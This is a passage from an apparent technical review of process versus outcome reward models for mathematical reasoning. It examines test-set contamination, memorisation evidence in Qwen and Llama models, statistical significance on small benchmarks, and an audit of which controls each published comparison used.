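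As a result, PRM800K contains labelled solutions to 90% of the official MATH test problems. Suppose someone trains a PRM on all of PRM800K and an ORM on the official training problems only. Both pick a correct solution on 78% of problems they have never seen, but the PRM manages 85% on problems whose labelled solutions it trained on (invented figures). On the full test set the ORM scores 78% and the PRM scores

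$$0.9 \times 85\% + 0.1 \times 78\% = 84.3\%$$

The whole 6.3-point lead comes from the overlap. On MATH500 the two models would tie.

Later groups removed the overlap from the training data. For its PRM trained on PRM800K, *PROCESSBENCH* dropped every training sample whose problem also appears in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen removed the samples that overlapped with their test set, which left about 265,000.

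The Qwen team's filter was probably essential. Their best-of-8 results for MATH include scores of 86.9% and 87.1%, which are impossible on MATH500 because each of its 500 problems is worth 0.2 points, so they presumably tested on the full 5,000 problems. If so, the filter had to remove all the samples from the 4,500 problems that OpenAI had moved, over a third of the problems in PRM800K. Their human-labelled PRM therefore had less varied training data than OpenAI's.

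Filters of this kind easily miss reworded problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) introduces a synthetic set of 11 million grade-school questions and checks it against the GSM8K test problems. It reports that 22 questions shared a run of 13 words with a test problem, and about 38,000 shared a run of eight. The researchers add that this check can't catch paraphrases and that they knew of no better one. Filtering a reward model's training data also doesn't remove any test problems that may have been in the base model's pretraining data.

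### Whether contamination affects every method alike

*Contamination* means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Lightman and colleagues think GPT-4's pretraining data probably included some MATH test problems, because people discuss them online. They removed the matches they found in their additional mathematics training text, but they don't strongly guarantee that none remain. They argue that contamination should affect all methods similarly, so it might inflate the scores slightly but leave the comparisons mostly unaffected.

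There is a good case that contamination didn't bias the comparison. The PRM, the ORM and majority voting all chose from the same candidates, so any memorised solution was available to all three. Both reward models started from GPT-4 and had the same opportunity to memorise. Lightman and colleagues read the solutions and saw no clear signs of memorisation. They also report that the PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time, which they take as a sign that the generator hadn't seen those problems.

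However, the argument relies on a memorised answer being equally useful to both reward models. An ORM learns to predict whether the final answer is right. If its base model has memorised that the answer is 14, the ORM can score a solution by checking the last line. The MATH training problems are as public as the test problems, so an ORM could learn this shortcut in training and use it in the test. A PRM has to judge every step, and the final answer isn't enough to determine whether step 2 is sound.

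The ORM of Uesato and colleagues may have learned to judge steps only because that was easier than computing the answer. A model that has memorized the answer doesn't need to compute it, so an ORM built on that model is less likely to learn to judge steps. Contamination would then help the ORM more than the PRM.

If a generator has memorised an answer and nearly all its candidates contain it, majority voting already succeeds, leaving little room for any reward model to improve the score. In the Qwen best-of-8 test on MATH, at least one candidate was right on 92.0% of problems and majority voting scored 87.1%, which leaves 4.9 points. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM and ORM scored 88.7% and 88.5%. These scores don't show how much of the generator's success came from memory and how much from skill, but either would reduce the room for improvement.

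In an invented example with both effects, the models have memorised 200 of 500 problems. On the other 300, the PRM picks a correct solution 60% of the time and the ORM 50%.

| Effect of memorisation | PRM | ORM | PRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 200 behave like the other 300) | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Both score 95% on the 200 | 74% | 68% | 6 points |
| On the 200, the ORM scores 95% and the PRM 85% | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

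In the second row, contamination affects every method equally, as claimed, but the PRM's lead still shrinks by 4 points because the two models now score the same on the memorised problems.

The bias could also go the other way. Websites often post MATH problems with worked solutions, and a PRM whose base model has memorized a worked solution could compare each step with it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

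#### The recent exams

Lightman and colleagues checked their result on exams that appeared after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data. The PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the rows of its table add up to 234. Weighting each exam by its number of questions in the table reproduces the overall scores for the PRM and majority voting, so 234 is probably right.

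The PRM's lead over the ORM was 9.1 points on the exams, against 5.8 on MATH500. If contamination had been shrinking the lead on MATH500, one would expect a larger lead on fresh problems. But the comparison is loose, because the exams used 100 candidates per question instead of 1,860 and most of their questions were on calculus, chemistry and physics.

The PRM answered roughly 22 more exam questions correctly than the ORM, with about 19 of the difference coming from the three Advanced Placement exams. The closest match to MATH is the AMC, a high-school competition that supplied many of the MATH problems. On the 84 AMC questions, the PRM scored 53.2% and the ORM 49.1%, a difference of about three questions. The exam test is decent evidence that contamination didn't create the PRM's lead, but it is almost no help in estimating how large the lead would be on uncontaminated competition problems.

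### How much the models have memorised

More recent comparisons mostly use open models, particularly Alibaba's Qwen family, and researchers can test those for memorisation directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a test problem and let them continue. They measured how often a model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. These are their results on MATH500 when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

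| Model | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Right answer from 60% of problem | Right answer from full problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 30.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 42.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 21.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish more than half of the problems verbatim. On LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems from May 2025, it finished none and answered 2% correctly. Contamination is the obvious explanation for the difference.

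The Llama row is a good control for the first column but a poor one for the second, because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the problems correctly even when given the full text. Its 2.4% on truncated problems therefore doesn't rule out memorisation. The instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B is a better comparison. It solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so some answers are evidently guessable or were memorised by Llama too. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 83.6% of the full problems and 31.8% of the truncated ones. This model generated the candidates in the Qwen team's best-of-8 tests, and the team built its 7-billion-parameter PRMs on it.

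Memorisation varies a lot between benchmarks. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME 2024 problems. It did so for none of the AIME 2025 problems and one of the 272 Minerva Math problems (0.4%). Averages over several benchmarks, like those in the previous two sections, therefore mix contaminated sets with apparently clean ones.

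These results also weaken one of Lightman and colleagues' arguments, because a generator that rarely solves a problem may still have seen it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH500 with a plain prompt, but 50.6% when Wu and colleagues put the same problems in its official chat format. The format hid much of the model's ability, and it could hide memorised answers in the same way.

#### Gains from meaningless rewards

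Contamination matters even more when researchers train the generator. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each solution 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose noticeably, but the same procedure had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Part of the Qwen model's gain came from adapting to the chat format, since its score rose towards what it had already achieved without that format. Wu and colleagues think the effect came mainly from training making memorised answers easier to retrieve.

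To test the contamination explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Rewards for accurate answers improved the Qwen model steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This supports the explanation, but the new test also differed in other ways. Evaluating an expression is a narrower skill than solving a competition problem. Wu and colleagues also replaced the right-or-wrong check with a graded score for closeness to the answer, because a model would almost never have matched the long decimals exactly.

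Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied the Qwen model after it had trained on meaningless rewards. On MATH500, the model became more confident of the correct answers but less able to predict the text as a whole. They also copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, which restored much of the trained model's accuracy up to layer 20. The effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no comparable pattern. Yan and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model retrieves stored answers in its middle layers instead of reasoning. They found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama3.1-8B or OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

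Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math as contaminated too, because scores on it rose sharply under meaningless rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the truncation test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one Minerva Math problem. Scores may therefore rise under meaningless rewards for reasons other than memorised test problems.

In comparisons of step rewards with answer checks, a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence on these benchmarks. The PURE and Conditional Reward Modeling experiments in the previous section both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH500, among other sets. Any reward may have produced some of the improvement in each arm. If that amount is the same in every arm, it doesn't affect the differences between them. A control arm with random rewards would show how large it is.

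#### Rewritten and newly written problems

Another way to test for memorisation is to change the problems. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 PhD students write two new versions of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. The simple version usually has different numbers but can be solved by the original method. The hard version requires a new method. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a memorised answer is always wrong.

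They tested 18 models and reported separately on the 164 problems that came from MATH's training set and the 115 that came from its test set. MetaMath-13B shows what training on a problem can do:

| Accuracy | Original problems | Simple rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B, training-set problems | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| MetaMath-13B, test-set problems | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, training-set problems | 59.2% | 50.0% |
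| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, test-set problems | 58.3% | 53.9% |

MetaMath-13B's advantage on training-set problems disappeared when the numbers in those problems were changed. A PRM trained on PRM800K and tested on all 5,000 test problems could have a similar advantage on the problems in its training data.

The Qwen model had a net loss of only five of the 67 test-set problems it had been solving. Such a small drop, in a model family that can reproduce so much of MATH500 verbatim, suggests that these models can often solve the problems they have memorised. Verbatim recall is therefore a poor measure of how inflated a score is. All 18 models did much worse on the hard rewrites, most by 10 to 25 points, but those problems are also more difficult. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on them and attributed about 40% to memorised methods or answers.

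GSM8K has similar issues. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on it, while the strongest models at the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to drop further. *DCR* (2025) assigns a high contamination risk to the GSM8K scores of Qwen2.5-3B (50.7%) and Qwen2.5-7B (59.5%).

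*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) covers more model families. Its contamination score is the percentage of problems on which a model's confidence in the text falls after it reads other examples from the same dataset, since such examples normally raise confidence in unfamiliar text. For MATH, the score ranged from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in between. For GSM8K, it ranged from 21.2% to 78.1%. The Llama family therefore looks clean in the truncation test and partly contaminated in this one, although the two studies used different Llama models.

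When the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators in GSM8K and kept everything else the same, every model's score fell to 0.0%. They regard memorisation as the only remaining explanation for the drop. It is the most likely one, but unfamiliar operator meanings also make examples more useful, and would lower the score even for a model that had never seen GSM8K.

All these studies test models that write solutions. A direct test of the claim by Lightman and colleagues would use reward models. Researchers could have a PRM and an ORM with the same base model rerank candidates for the original problems and for the simple rewrites. If the PRM's lead grows on the rewrites, contamination was reducing its measured lead on the originals. They could also add candidates that end in the original problem's answer, which is wrong for the rewrite, and check which reward model ranks them first more often.

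### What 500 problems can detect

Even a perfectly clean test set gives a noisy score. If a method solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the PRM at 78.2% on 500 problems, this is 1.8 points. A 95% interval runs from about 74.6% to 81.8%.

Comparing two methods on the same problems is usually more precise than the two separate intervals suggest, because an easy problem helps both and a very hard one defeats both. Only the disagreements matter. If method A alone solves $b$ problems and method B alone solves $c$, the paired test (McNemar's test) uses

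$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose that on 500 test problems, the PRM solves 25 that the ORM misses, and the ORM solves 15 that the PRM misses. The PRM leads by 10 problems, or 2 percentage points, and the methods disagree on 40, so $z = 10/\sqrt{40} = 1.58$. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time. With the same rates on 5,000 problems, the PRM leads by 100 with 400 disagreements, so $z = 100/20 = 5.0$, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

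The next table shows this for test sets of different sizes. The last column gives the lead at which $z$ reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96, assuming that the two methods disagree on 8% of problems, as in the example.

| Test set | Problems | Standard error at 78.2% | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-problem subset | 100 | 4.1 points | 5.5 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
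| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Full MATH test set | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 test problems into training, which made their standard error about three times as large. Their own result is still statistically significant at the 5% level. The PRM solved 391 problems and the ORM 362, a difference of 29. The value of $z$ depends on the number of problems that only one of the models solved. It would be 3.7 with 60 such problems and 2.4 with 150. Even if the two models' successes were unrelated, which would mean about 187 such problems, $z$ would be 2.1.

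Many later results are much closer. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), six PRMs each picked from 64 candidates per problem on MATH500. Four scored between 75.4% and 77.8%, a range of 12 problems, and two of those four differed by a single problem. The paper's own PRM scored 81.6%, 19 problems ahead of the next best. That lead is significant if the two PRMs disagree on 40 problems ($z$ = 3.0), but just misses significance if they disagree on 100 ($z$ = 1.9). Agrawal and colleagues tested on a subset of 100 MATH500 problems, where a lead of a few points could easily be noise.

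AIME 2024 is worse still, with only 30 problems. The $z$ formula is unreliable for so few, so the probabilities here are exact. If one method solves five problems that the other misses, and the other solves none that the first misses, the chance of a split this one-sided between equally good methods is $2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 6%. With six problems it is about 3%. So a lead on AIME 2024 has to be at least six problems, or 20 points, to pass the usual 5% test. The four-problem leads in the last two sections, one for an ORM over a PRM and one for step rewards over answer checks, are both too small.

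The error bars in published plots often leave out the variation that comes from the choice of test problems. For their large-scale comparison, Lightman and colleagues drew many subsets of the 1,860 candidate solutions to each problem and plotted how much the scores varied. For the small-scale one, they plotted the variation between three training runs. Both methods keep the same 500 problems, so neither shows how much the result would change with another 500.

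Averaging over settings has the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues average over nine settings, but all nine use the same 500 problems. If some of those problems happen to suit one reward model, they may well suit it in every setting, and the average will keep that bias.

### Choosing a model by its test error

A test score is also too good if the researchers used it to choose the model, as Uesato and colleagues did when they picked one of five epochs of reinforcement learning for each generator. Their validation set contained only 256 problems. At an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the set would have been a poor guide to small differences between epochs.

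The resulting bias depends on how similar the five models are. Suppose all five are equally good and any two disagree on 8% of the 1,319 test problems. The gap between two of their scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which corresponds to an independent random error of about 0.55 points in each score. The highest of five such errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen model would look about 0.6 points better than it is.

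The selection bias matters for some comparisons in the study and not for others. The ORM-trained and PRM-trained generators (12.7% and 12.9% error) both went through the same selection, so most of the bias cancels. In the main comparison, only the outcome-supervised generator went through it. Correcting for this would widen that generator's gap to the process-supervised one from 1.2 points to perhaps 1.8. That is still fairly small, so the study's conclusion that the two have similar final-answer error holds.

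### Trace error on 200 solutions

Trace error is harder to measure because people have to read the solutions. For each model, Uesato and colleagues used 200 problems whose final answers it got right. The models solve different problems, so their samples differ and the paired test can't be used. A stronger model's sample may also contain harder problems.

The large differences are probably too large to come from sampling error alone. The outcome-supervised generator had 19.8% trace error and the process-supervised one 11.4%, a gap of 8.4 points with a standard error of about 3.6 points ($z = 2.3$). This standard error covers only the chance involved in which solutions the annotators read. Disagreement between annotators adds more uncertainty, and the ranges that Uesato and colleagues report for the two models overlap heavily (7.9% to 31.7% and 4.8% to 18.0%).

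The small differences between reward models are not statistically significant. The gap between reranking with the ORM (4.4%) and with the PRM (3.5%) is 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. Annotators would have to read about 3,600 solutions per model for a gap this size to reach significance at these rates. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so with one solution per problem, even the whole test set would be too small to show which reward model leads to better reasoning.

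## Which published comparisons controlled for what

None of the comparisons described so far matches its two arms on every design choice. Most match what takes no extra effort, such as the candidates that both reward models score, but do not match the choices that would take many more resources. In two of four additional studies, the PRM and the ORM trained on different solutions. In the third they trained on one shared pool, and in the fourth they probably did.

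### Arms trained on different solutions

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* whether a reward model trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones. They trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH's five difficulty levels and tested on all of MATH500, using the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open family of mathematics models.

The PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, which cover solutions by a GPT-4 model. The ORM was trained on 32 new solutions per problem, sampled from the study's own language model. A third, combined reward model was trained on both sets and judged each step as well as the final answer. The ORM and the PRM had the same base model, learning rate and number of epochs, but the ORM had the advantage of training on solutions much like the test candidates.

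These are the scores on MATH500 with 1,024 candidates per problem. The last two rows use Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels instead of human ones.

| Generator and reward model | Selection | Majority voting | PRM | ORM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 7B | weighted voting | 37.1% | 40.5% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 7B and 7B | reranking | 37.1% | 31.6% | 32.8% | 36.7% |
| 34B and 34B | weighted voting | 46.5% | 48.9% | 49.9% | 52.5% |
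| 34B and 34B | reranking | 46.5% | 43.1% | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| 34B and 7B | weighted voting | 46.5% | 48.3% | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 34B and 7B | reranking | 46.5% | 41.5% | 37.3% | 43.0% |
| 7B and 7B, Monte Carlo labels | weighted voting | 42.2% | 43.1% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| 7B and 7B, Monte Carlo labels | reranking | 42.2% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 37.2% |

The PRM and the ORM are within about 1.2 points of each other in seven of the eight rows. In the other row, where small reward models rerank a large generator's solutions, the PRM leads by 4.2 points. With either model, plain reranking did worse than majority voting in every row, so these reward models were too weak to pick a single solution reliably.

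Whether the ORM or the PRM wins also depends on the number of candidates. In the first row's setting, the ORM led by 1.8 points with 16 candidates, and the PRM was slightly ahead only at 512. On the hard problems, the 7B PRM beat the 7B ORM with weighted voting (22.8% against 21.2%), but the 34B ORM beat the 34B PRM (30.2% against 29.4%). Sun and colleagues' statement that PRMs do slightly better on these problems therefore does not hold for the 34B models.

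With human step labels and weighted voting, the combined model beat the better of the other two by 2.3 points at 7B and 2.6 at 34B. It also trained on both datasets, and no arm received the same amount of extra data with only one kind of label, so part of the gain could come from the extra data. That is less likely to explain the whole gain, because the combined model also had extra data with Monte Carlo labels but gained only 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that adding answer checks to Monte Carlo labels gives the model little new information, since those labels already come from final answers.

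They also trained 7B generators with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They chose when to stop training using 500 validation problems separate from the test set, a precaution that few of the other studies took.

| Training problems | Final answers known for | PRM reward | Started from PRM800K data | Started from MetaMath data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | levels 1–3 | no | 27.4% | 32.2% |
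| All levels | all levels | no | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| All levels | levels 1–3 | yes | 29.4% | 34.0% |

The PRM arm beats the arm trained on the same problems by 3.8 and 2.8 points, even though it had fewer final answers. Oddly, adding hard problems with known answers made the generator slightly worse, so the fairer comparison may be with the arm in the first row, which the PRM arm beats by 2.0 and 1.8 points, or about ten problems. A PPO run on the easy problems with the PRM reward would have shown how much of the lead depends on the hard problems.

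#### Step labels behind answer labels

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, marks for each reward model whether it learned from step labels, answer labels or both. Its own method uses both. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, starting from $p_0 = 1$. For each step the model predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes an earlier mistake:

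$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the first step has a break probability of 0.1, so $p_1 = 0.9$. The second has a break probability of 0.6 and a repair probability of 0.1, so $p_2$ = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. If the third step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, the score rises to about 0.79. Conditional Reward Modeling has no repair term, so its score would be 0.34. Step labels train the $p_t$ of the labelled steps. A final-answer label is applied only to the last $p_t$, but it also trains the earlier steps because each $p_t$ depends on the one before.

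The researchers trained all the reward models from the same base, Qwen3-4B. These include a plain PRM and an *outcome-supervised value model* (OVM), an ORM that learns to predict the final verdict at every step. The reranking column averages results on MATH500 over six generators and five candidate counts. The last column gives a generator's average over six benchmarks after reinforcement learning with each reward model.

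| Reward model | Labels | Reranking | ProcessBench F1 | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PRM | steps | 69.1% | 56.6 | 59.0% |
| OVM | answers | 73.9% | 37.6 | 62.9% |
| State propagation | steps | 72.0% | 58.3 | 59.8% |
| State propagation | answers | 74.2% | 56.2 | 61.6% |
| State propagation | both | 74.4% | 65.8 | 65.4% |
| None (answer check only) | answers | not applicable | not applicable | 63.0% |

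The model with answer labels beats the plain PRM with all six generators, by 4.8 points on average. This is the reverse of the OpenAI result, and several differences between the arms could explain it:

- The labels come from different datasets. The step labels are a random 20% of PRM800K. The answer labels come from AceMath-RM, a newer reward-model dataset, and each training batch holds three answer-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one.
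- The answer labels are unusually clean. AceMath-RM's builders used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to keep only high-confidence examples, which should remove many false positives. An ordinary answer check has no such filter.
- The last step's score ranks the solutions, a rule that tends not to suit PRMs trained on human labels.
- One generator accounts for much of the gap. On solutions from a Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the plain PRM picked a correct solution 46.0% of the time, below the 51.6% for a single random sample. The OVM reached 62.4%. Without that generator the OVM's average lead is 2.5 points.

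The last-step rule can't explain the beam-search results. The generator, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 65.8% of MATH500 with one sample in the reranking test. Beam search guided by the plain PRM scored lower, between 53.6% and 62.3% depending on PRM size and beam width, while search guided by the OVM scored between 67.9% and 75.2%. A PRM whose guidance gives worse results than a single unguided sample has probably learned from too little data or from solutions too unlike the generator's.

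The ablation rows are a closer test because the architecture is the same and only the labels differ. Answer labels were better for reranking by 2.2 points, and step labels were better for locating errors by 2.1. The OVM and the answer-labelled state-propagation model both learned from answers, but the OVM scored 37.6 on ProcessBench and the other model scored 56.2. A large part of an ORM's apparent inability to find mistakes therefore comes from its training setup. This is roughly what Jia and colleagues' theory predicts, since it attributes more to algorithms than to the signal.

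The reinforcement-learning column calls for caution because the reward models were used only when all eight sampled answers to a problem were wrong. Otherwise, the answer check determined the reward. With both labels, state propagation beat the answer check by 2.4 points, but the whole lead came from AIME, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3%. Across the other five benchmarks, the answer check was ahead by 0.2 points.

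### Arms trained on the same solutions

Chen and colleagues, whose two-output reward model was covered under Monte Carlo labels, retrained an ORM, a PRM and two Monte Carlo variants on three base models. Each base model got about 225,000 solutions, 15 for each of roughly 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. DeepSeek-V3 judged the steps for the PRM. The reranking results are averages over five random seeds, and the search results are averages over three.

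The averages below cover three base models, with 128, 256 and 512 candidates for reranking and four search sizes for beam search. None of the reward models trained on Gaokao2023, the Chinese exam set.

| PRM's average lead over the ORM | GSM8K | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Beam search | −1.3 points | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

In reranking, the PRM did better than the ORM in 24 of 27 settings and led by 1.3 points overall. This lead is fairly consistent but small, about five or six problems on MATH500. In beam search, the ranking reversed on GSM8K, where the ORM did better in 11 of 12 settings, but the PRM still did better in 11 of 12 on MATH500. A paper that tested only beam search on GSM8K would favor answer labels, even if it controlled everything else perfectly.

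The search results have some selection bias because Chen and colleagues report each arm's results at the beam width that did best on the test problems. Both arms got the same number of attempts, so the bias shouldn't favor either one much.

The PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did slightly worse than the PRM trained on judged labels. On average, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels beat the ORM by 0.9 points, and the one trained on entropy-regularized labels beat it by 0.6. In the paper that introduced them, entropy-regularized labels had outperformed plain Monte Carlo labels.

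In a separate test in the same paper, Chen and colleagues reranked with public reward models from the RLHFlow project, without retraining them. With 256 candidates, the public PRM scored 56.6% and the public ORM 51.4%. This 5.2-point lead is about four times the average lead for the models they trained themselves. The two tests also differ in generators and data, so the larger lead doesn't measure the effect of matching, but it does suggest caution about comparing reward models that someone else has released.

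Two details remain unmatched. The ORM and the PRM trained on differently placed targets, as in OpenAI's small-scale experiment. The paper's own two-output model also used a weight to combine its two scores, set separately for each base model and benchmark at values from 1.0 to 3.5. The paper doesn't mention a validation set for choosing the weight. The two-output model's average lead over the PRM, between 1.1 and 2.6 points, may come partly from that tuning. The weight doesn't affect the comparison of the PRM with the ORM.

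Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves with more data and larger models. They also compared a PRM with an ORM at 9 and about 32 billion parameters. Each is a single reward model trained on roughly 40% chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. The two recipes differ in the mathematics portion, where the PRM received Monte Carlo step labels. For code and chat, it had only the final label. The paper's list of differences between the recipes doesn't include the choice of solutions, so the two models probably shared their data.

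On MATH500 with 64 candidates, the PRM beat the ORM at both sizes, 9B and 32B. The 9B PRM also did better than the ORM on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 32B PRM did better on GPQA and worse on LiveCodeBench. Hou and colleagues show the scores only in plots. They conclude that a PRM generalises poorly to tasks without step labels in its training data.

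That conclusion is reasonable advice for someone building one reward model for many tasks, but it is weaker as evidence about step-level supervision because the step labels covered only mathematics. The GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores show only how those labels affected performance in other subjects, and an effect that changes sign with model size could easily be noise.

The training solutions came from their own GLM models, but they repeated the test with candidates from Llama3-8B-Instruct. The PRM was still generally ahead on MATH500 and GSM8K, so its lead in mathematics held with one other generator.

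They never trained a generator on the PRM, because of the generalization problem. Their ORM results suggest that a lead in reranking may not carry over to generator training. Using the ORM to pick from more samples improved accuracy considerably more than training the generator with the same number of samples did.

### The audit

The table marks a design choice as *controlled* only if the two arms match on it. For the label budget, that means equal annotator time or equal compute, since the next column covers the solutions. In rows about training a generator, "training solutions" means the training problems and "same generator" means the starting model. A scoring rule counts as controlled if it suits the labels and the researchers either fixed it beforehand or chose it without using the test problems. The test column requires that both arms faced the same problems and that neither trained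 on labelled solutions to them. The last column requires an average over random seeds or a problem-by-problem test. Redrawing candidates from one pool doesn't count.

| Comparison | Label budget | Training solutions | Same generator | Same base model | Scoring rule | Use | Test subset and overlap | Seeds or paired tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato, reward models | not controlled | not controlled | controlled | not controlled | not reported | reranking | controlled | not reported |
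| Uesato, generators | not controlled | not controlled | not controlled | controlled | does not apply | training | controlled | not reported |
| Lightman, large scale | not controlled | not controlled | controlled | controlled | not controlled | reranking | controlled | not controlled |
| Lightman, small scale | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | not controlled | reranking | controlled | controlled |
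| Math-Shepherd | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | not reported | reranking | controlled | not reported |
| Entropy-Regularized PRM | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | not reported | reranking | not reported | not reported |
| Yuan | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | not reported | reranking | not reported | not reported |
| Zhang (Qwen), label sources | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | not controlled | reranking | controlled | not reported |
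| Zhang (Qwen), 72B PRM and ORM | not controlled | not controlled | controlled | not reported | not reported | reranking | not reported | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues, reward models | not controlled | not controlled | controlled | controlled | not reported | reranking | controlled | not reported |
| Sun, generators | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | does not apply | training | controlled | not reported |
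| Hou and colleagues | not controlled | not reported | controlled | controlled | controlled | reranking | not reported | not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | not controlled | controlled | controlled | controlled | not reported | reranking, search | controlled | controlled |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | not controlled | not controlled | controlled | controlled | not controlled | reranking, search, training | controlled | not reported |

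For the studies from earlier sections, the verdicts are short:

- Uesato's reward models: the near tie says little about which label is better.
- Uesato's generators: supervision is only one of several differences between the arms.
- Lightman at large scale: this is a contest between two best efforts.
- Lightman at small scale: it isolates the labels better than any other experiment with human-like step labels.
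- Math-Shepherd: the match is good apart from compute.
- Entropy-Regularized PRM: the hard-label PRM is the fair rival for the ORM.
- Yuan: the comparison with Monte Carlo labels is well matched, but an ordinary ORM is missing.
- Zhang's label sources: only the Monte Carlo and judge labels make a fair pair.
- Zhang's 72B models: the tie on best-of-8 compares two products.

### Which controls are common and which are rare

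The most common control is using the same generator (13 of the 14 rows), followed by using the same base model (12 rows). Both are easy to do, because one pool of candidates can be used for every reward model, and starting two reward models from the same weights takes no extra work. Ten rows also control the test problems, largely because MATH500 comes with a standard training split that excludes it.

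Only half the comparisons in the table control for which solutions the models were trained on. Doing so takes more work, because the step-labelled arm usually has an existing dataset and the outcome reward model (ORM) needs its own solutions in any case.

No row controls the label budget. Where the arms share their solutions, the step labels are an extra expense, and nobody has given the ORM an equal budget for more solutions. Doing so might not close the gap. In a scaling test with their two-output model, Chen and colleagues held the number of problems at 15,000 and raised the number of solutions to each from 8 to 15 to 30. Accuracy on MATH500 with 128 candidates went from 61.3% to 62.0% and back to 61.3%. If an ordinary ORM behaves the same way, the money would have to go on new problems to be useful. Hou and colleagues likewise found that more problems helped a reward model more than additional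 solutions to the same ones.

Scoring rules are controlled almost as rarely, in only one of the twelve rows where they are relevant. That row is for the comparison by Hou and colleagues, who used the last-step rule that earlier work had found best for reranking.

Two rows of the table list seeds, and none lists a paired test. The lack of a paired test is the strangest omission because running one would require no new experiments. Both reward models already choose from the same candidates for the same problems, so anyone could run the test from a list of which problems each model got right.

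### Does the lead shrink as controls are added?

The rows can be sorted by whether the arms shared their training solutions, since the other common controls barely vary. These are the PRM's leads over an ORM in reranking on MATH500, across the generators and settings each study tried:

| Comparison | Shared training solutions | Source of step labels | PRM's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman, large scale | no | people | 5.8 |
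| Zhang (Qwen), 72B, 64 candidates | no | completions and a judge | 5.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 1,024 candidates | no | people | −1.2 to 4.2 |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | no | people | −16.4 to −0.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | yes | completions | −0.2 to 4.1 |
| Entropy-Regularized PRM, hard labels | yes | completions | 0.4 to 1.4 |
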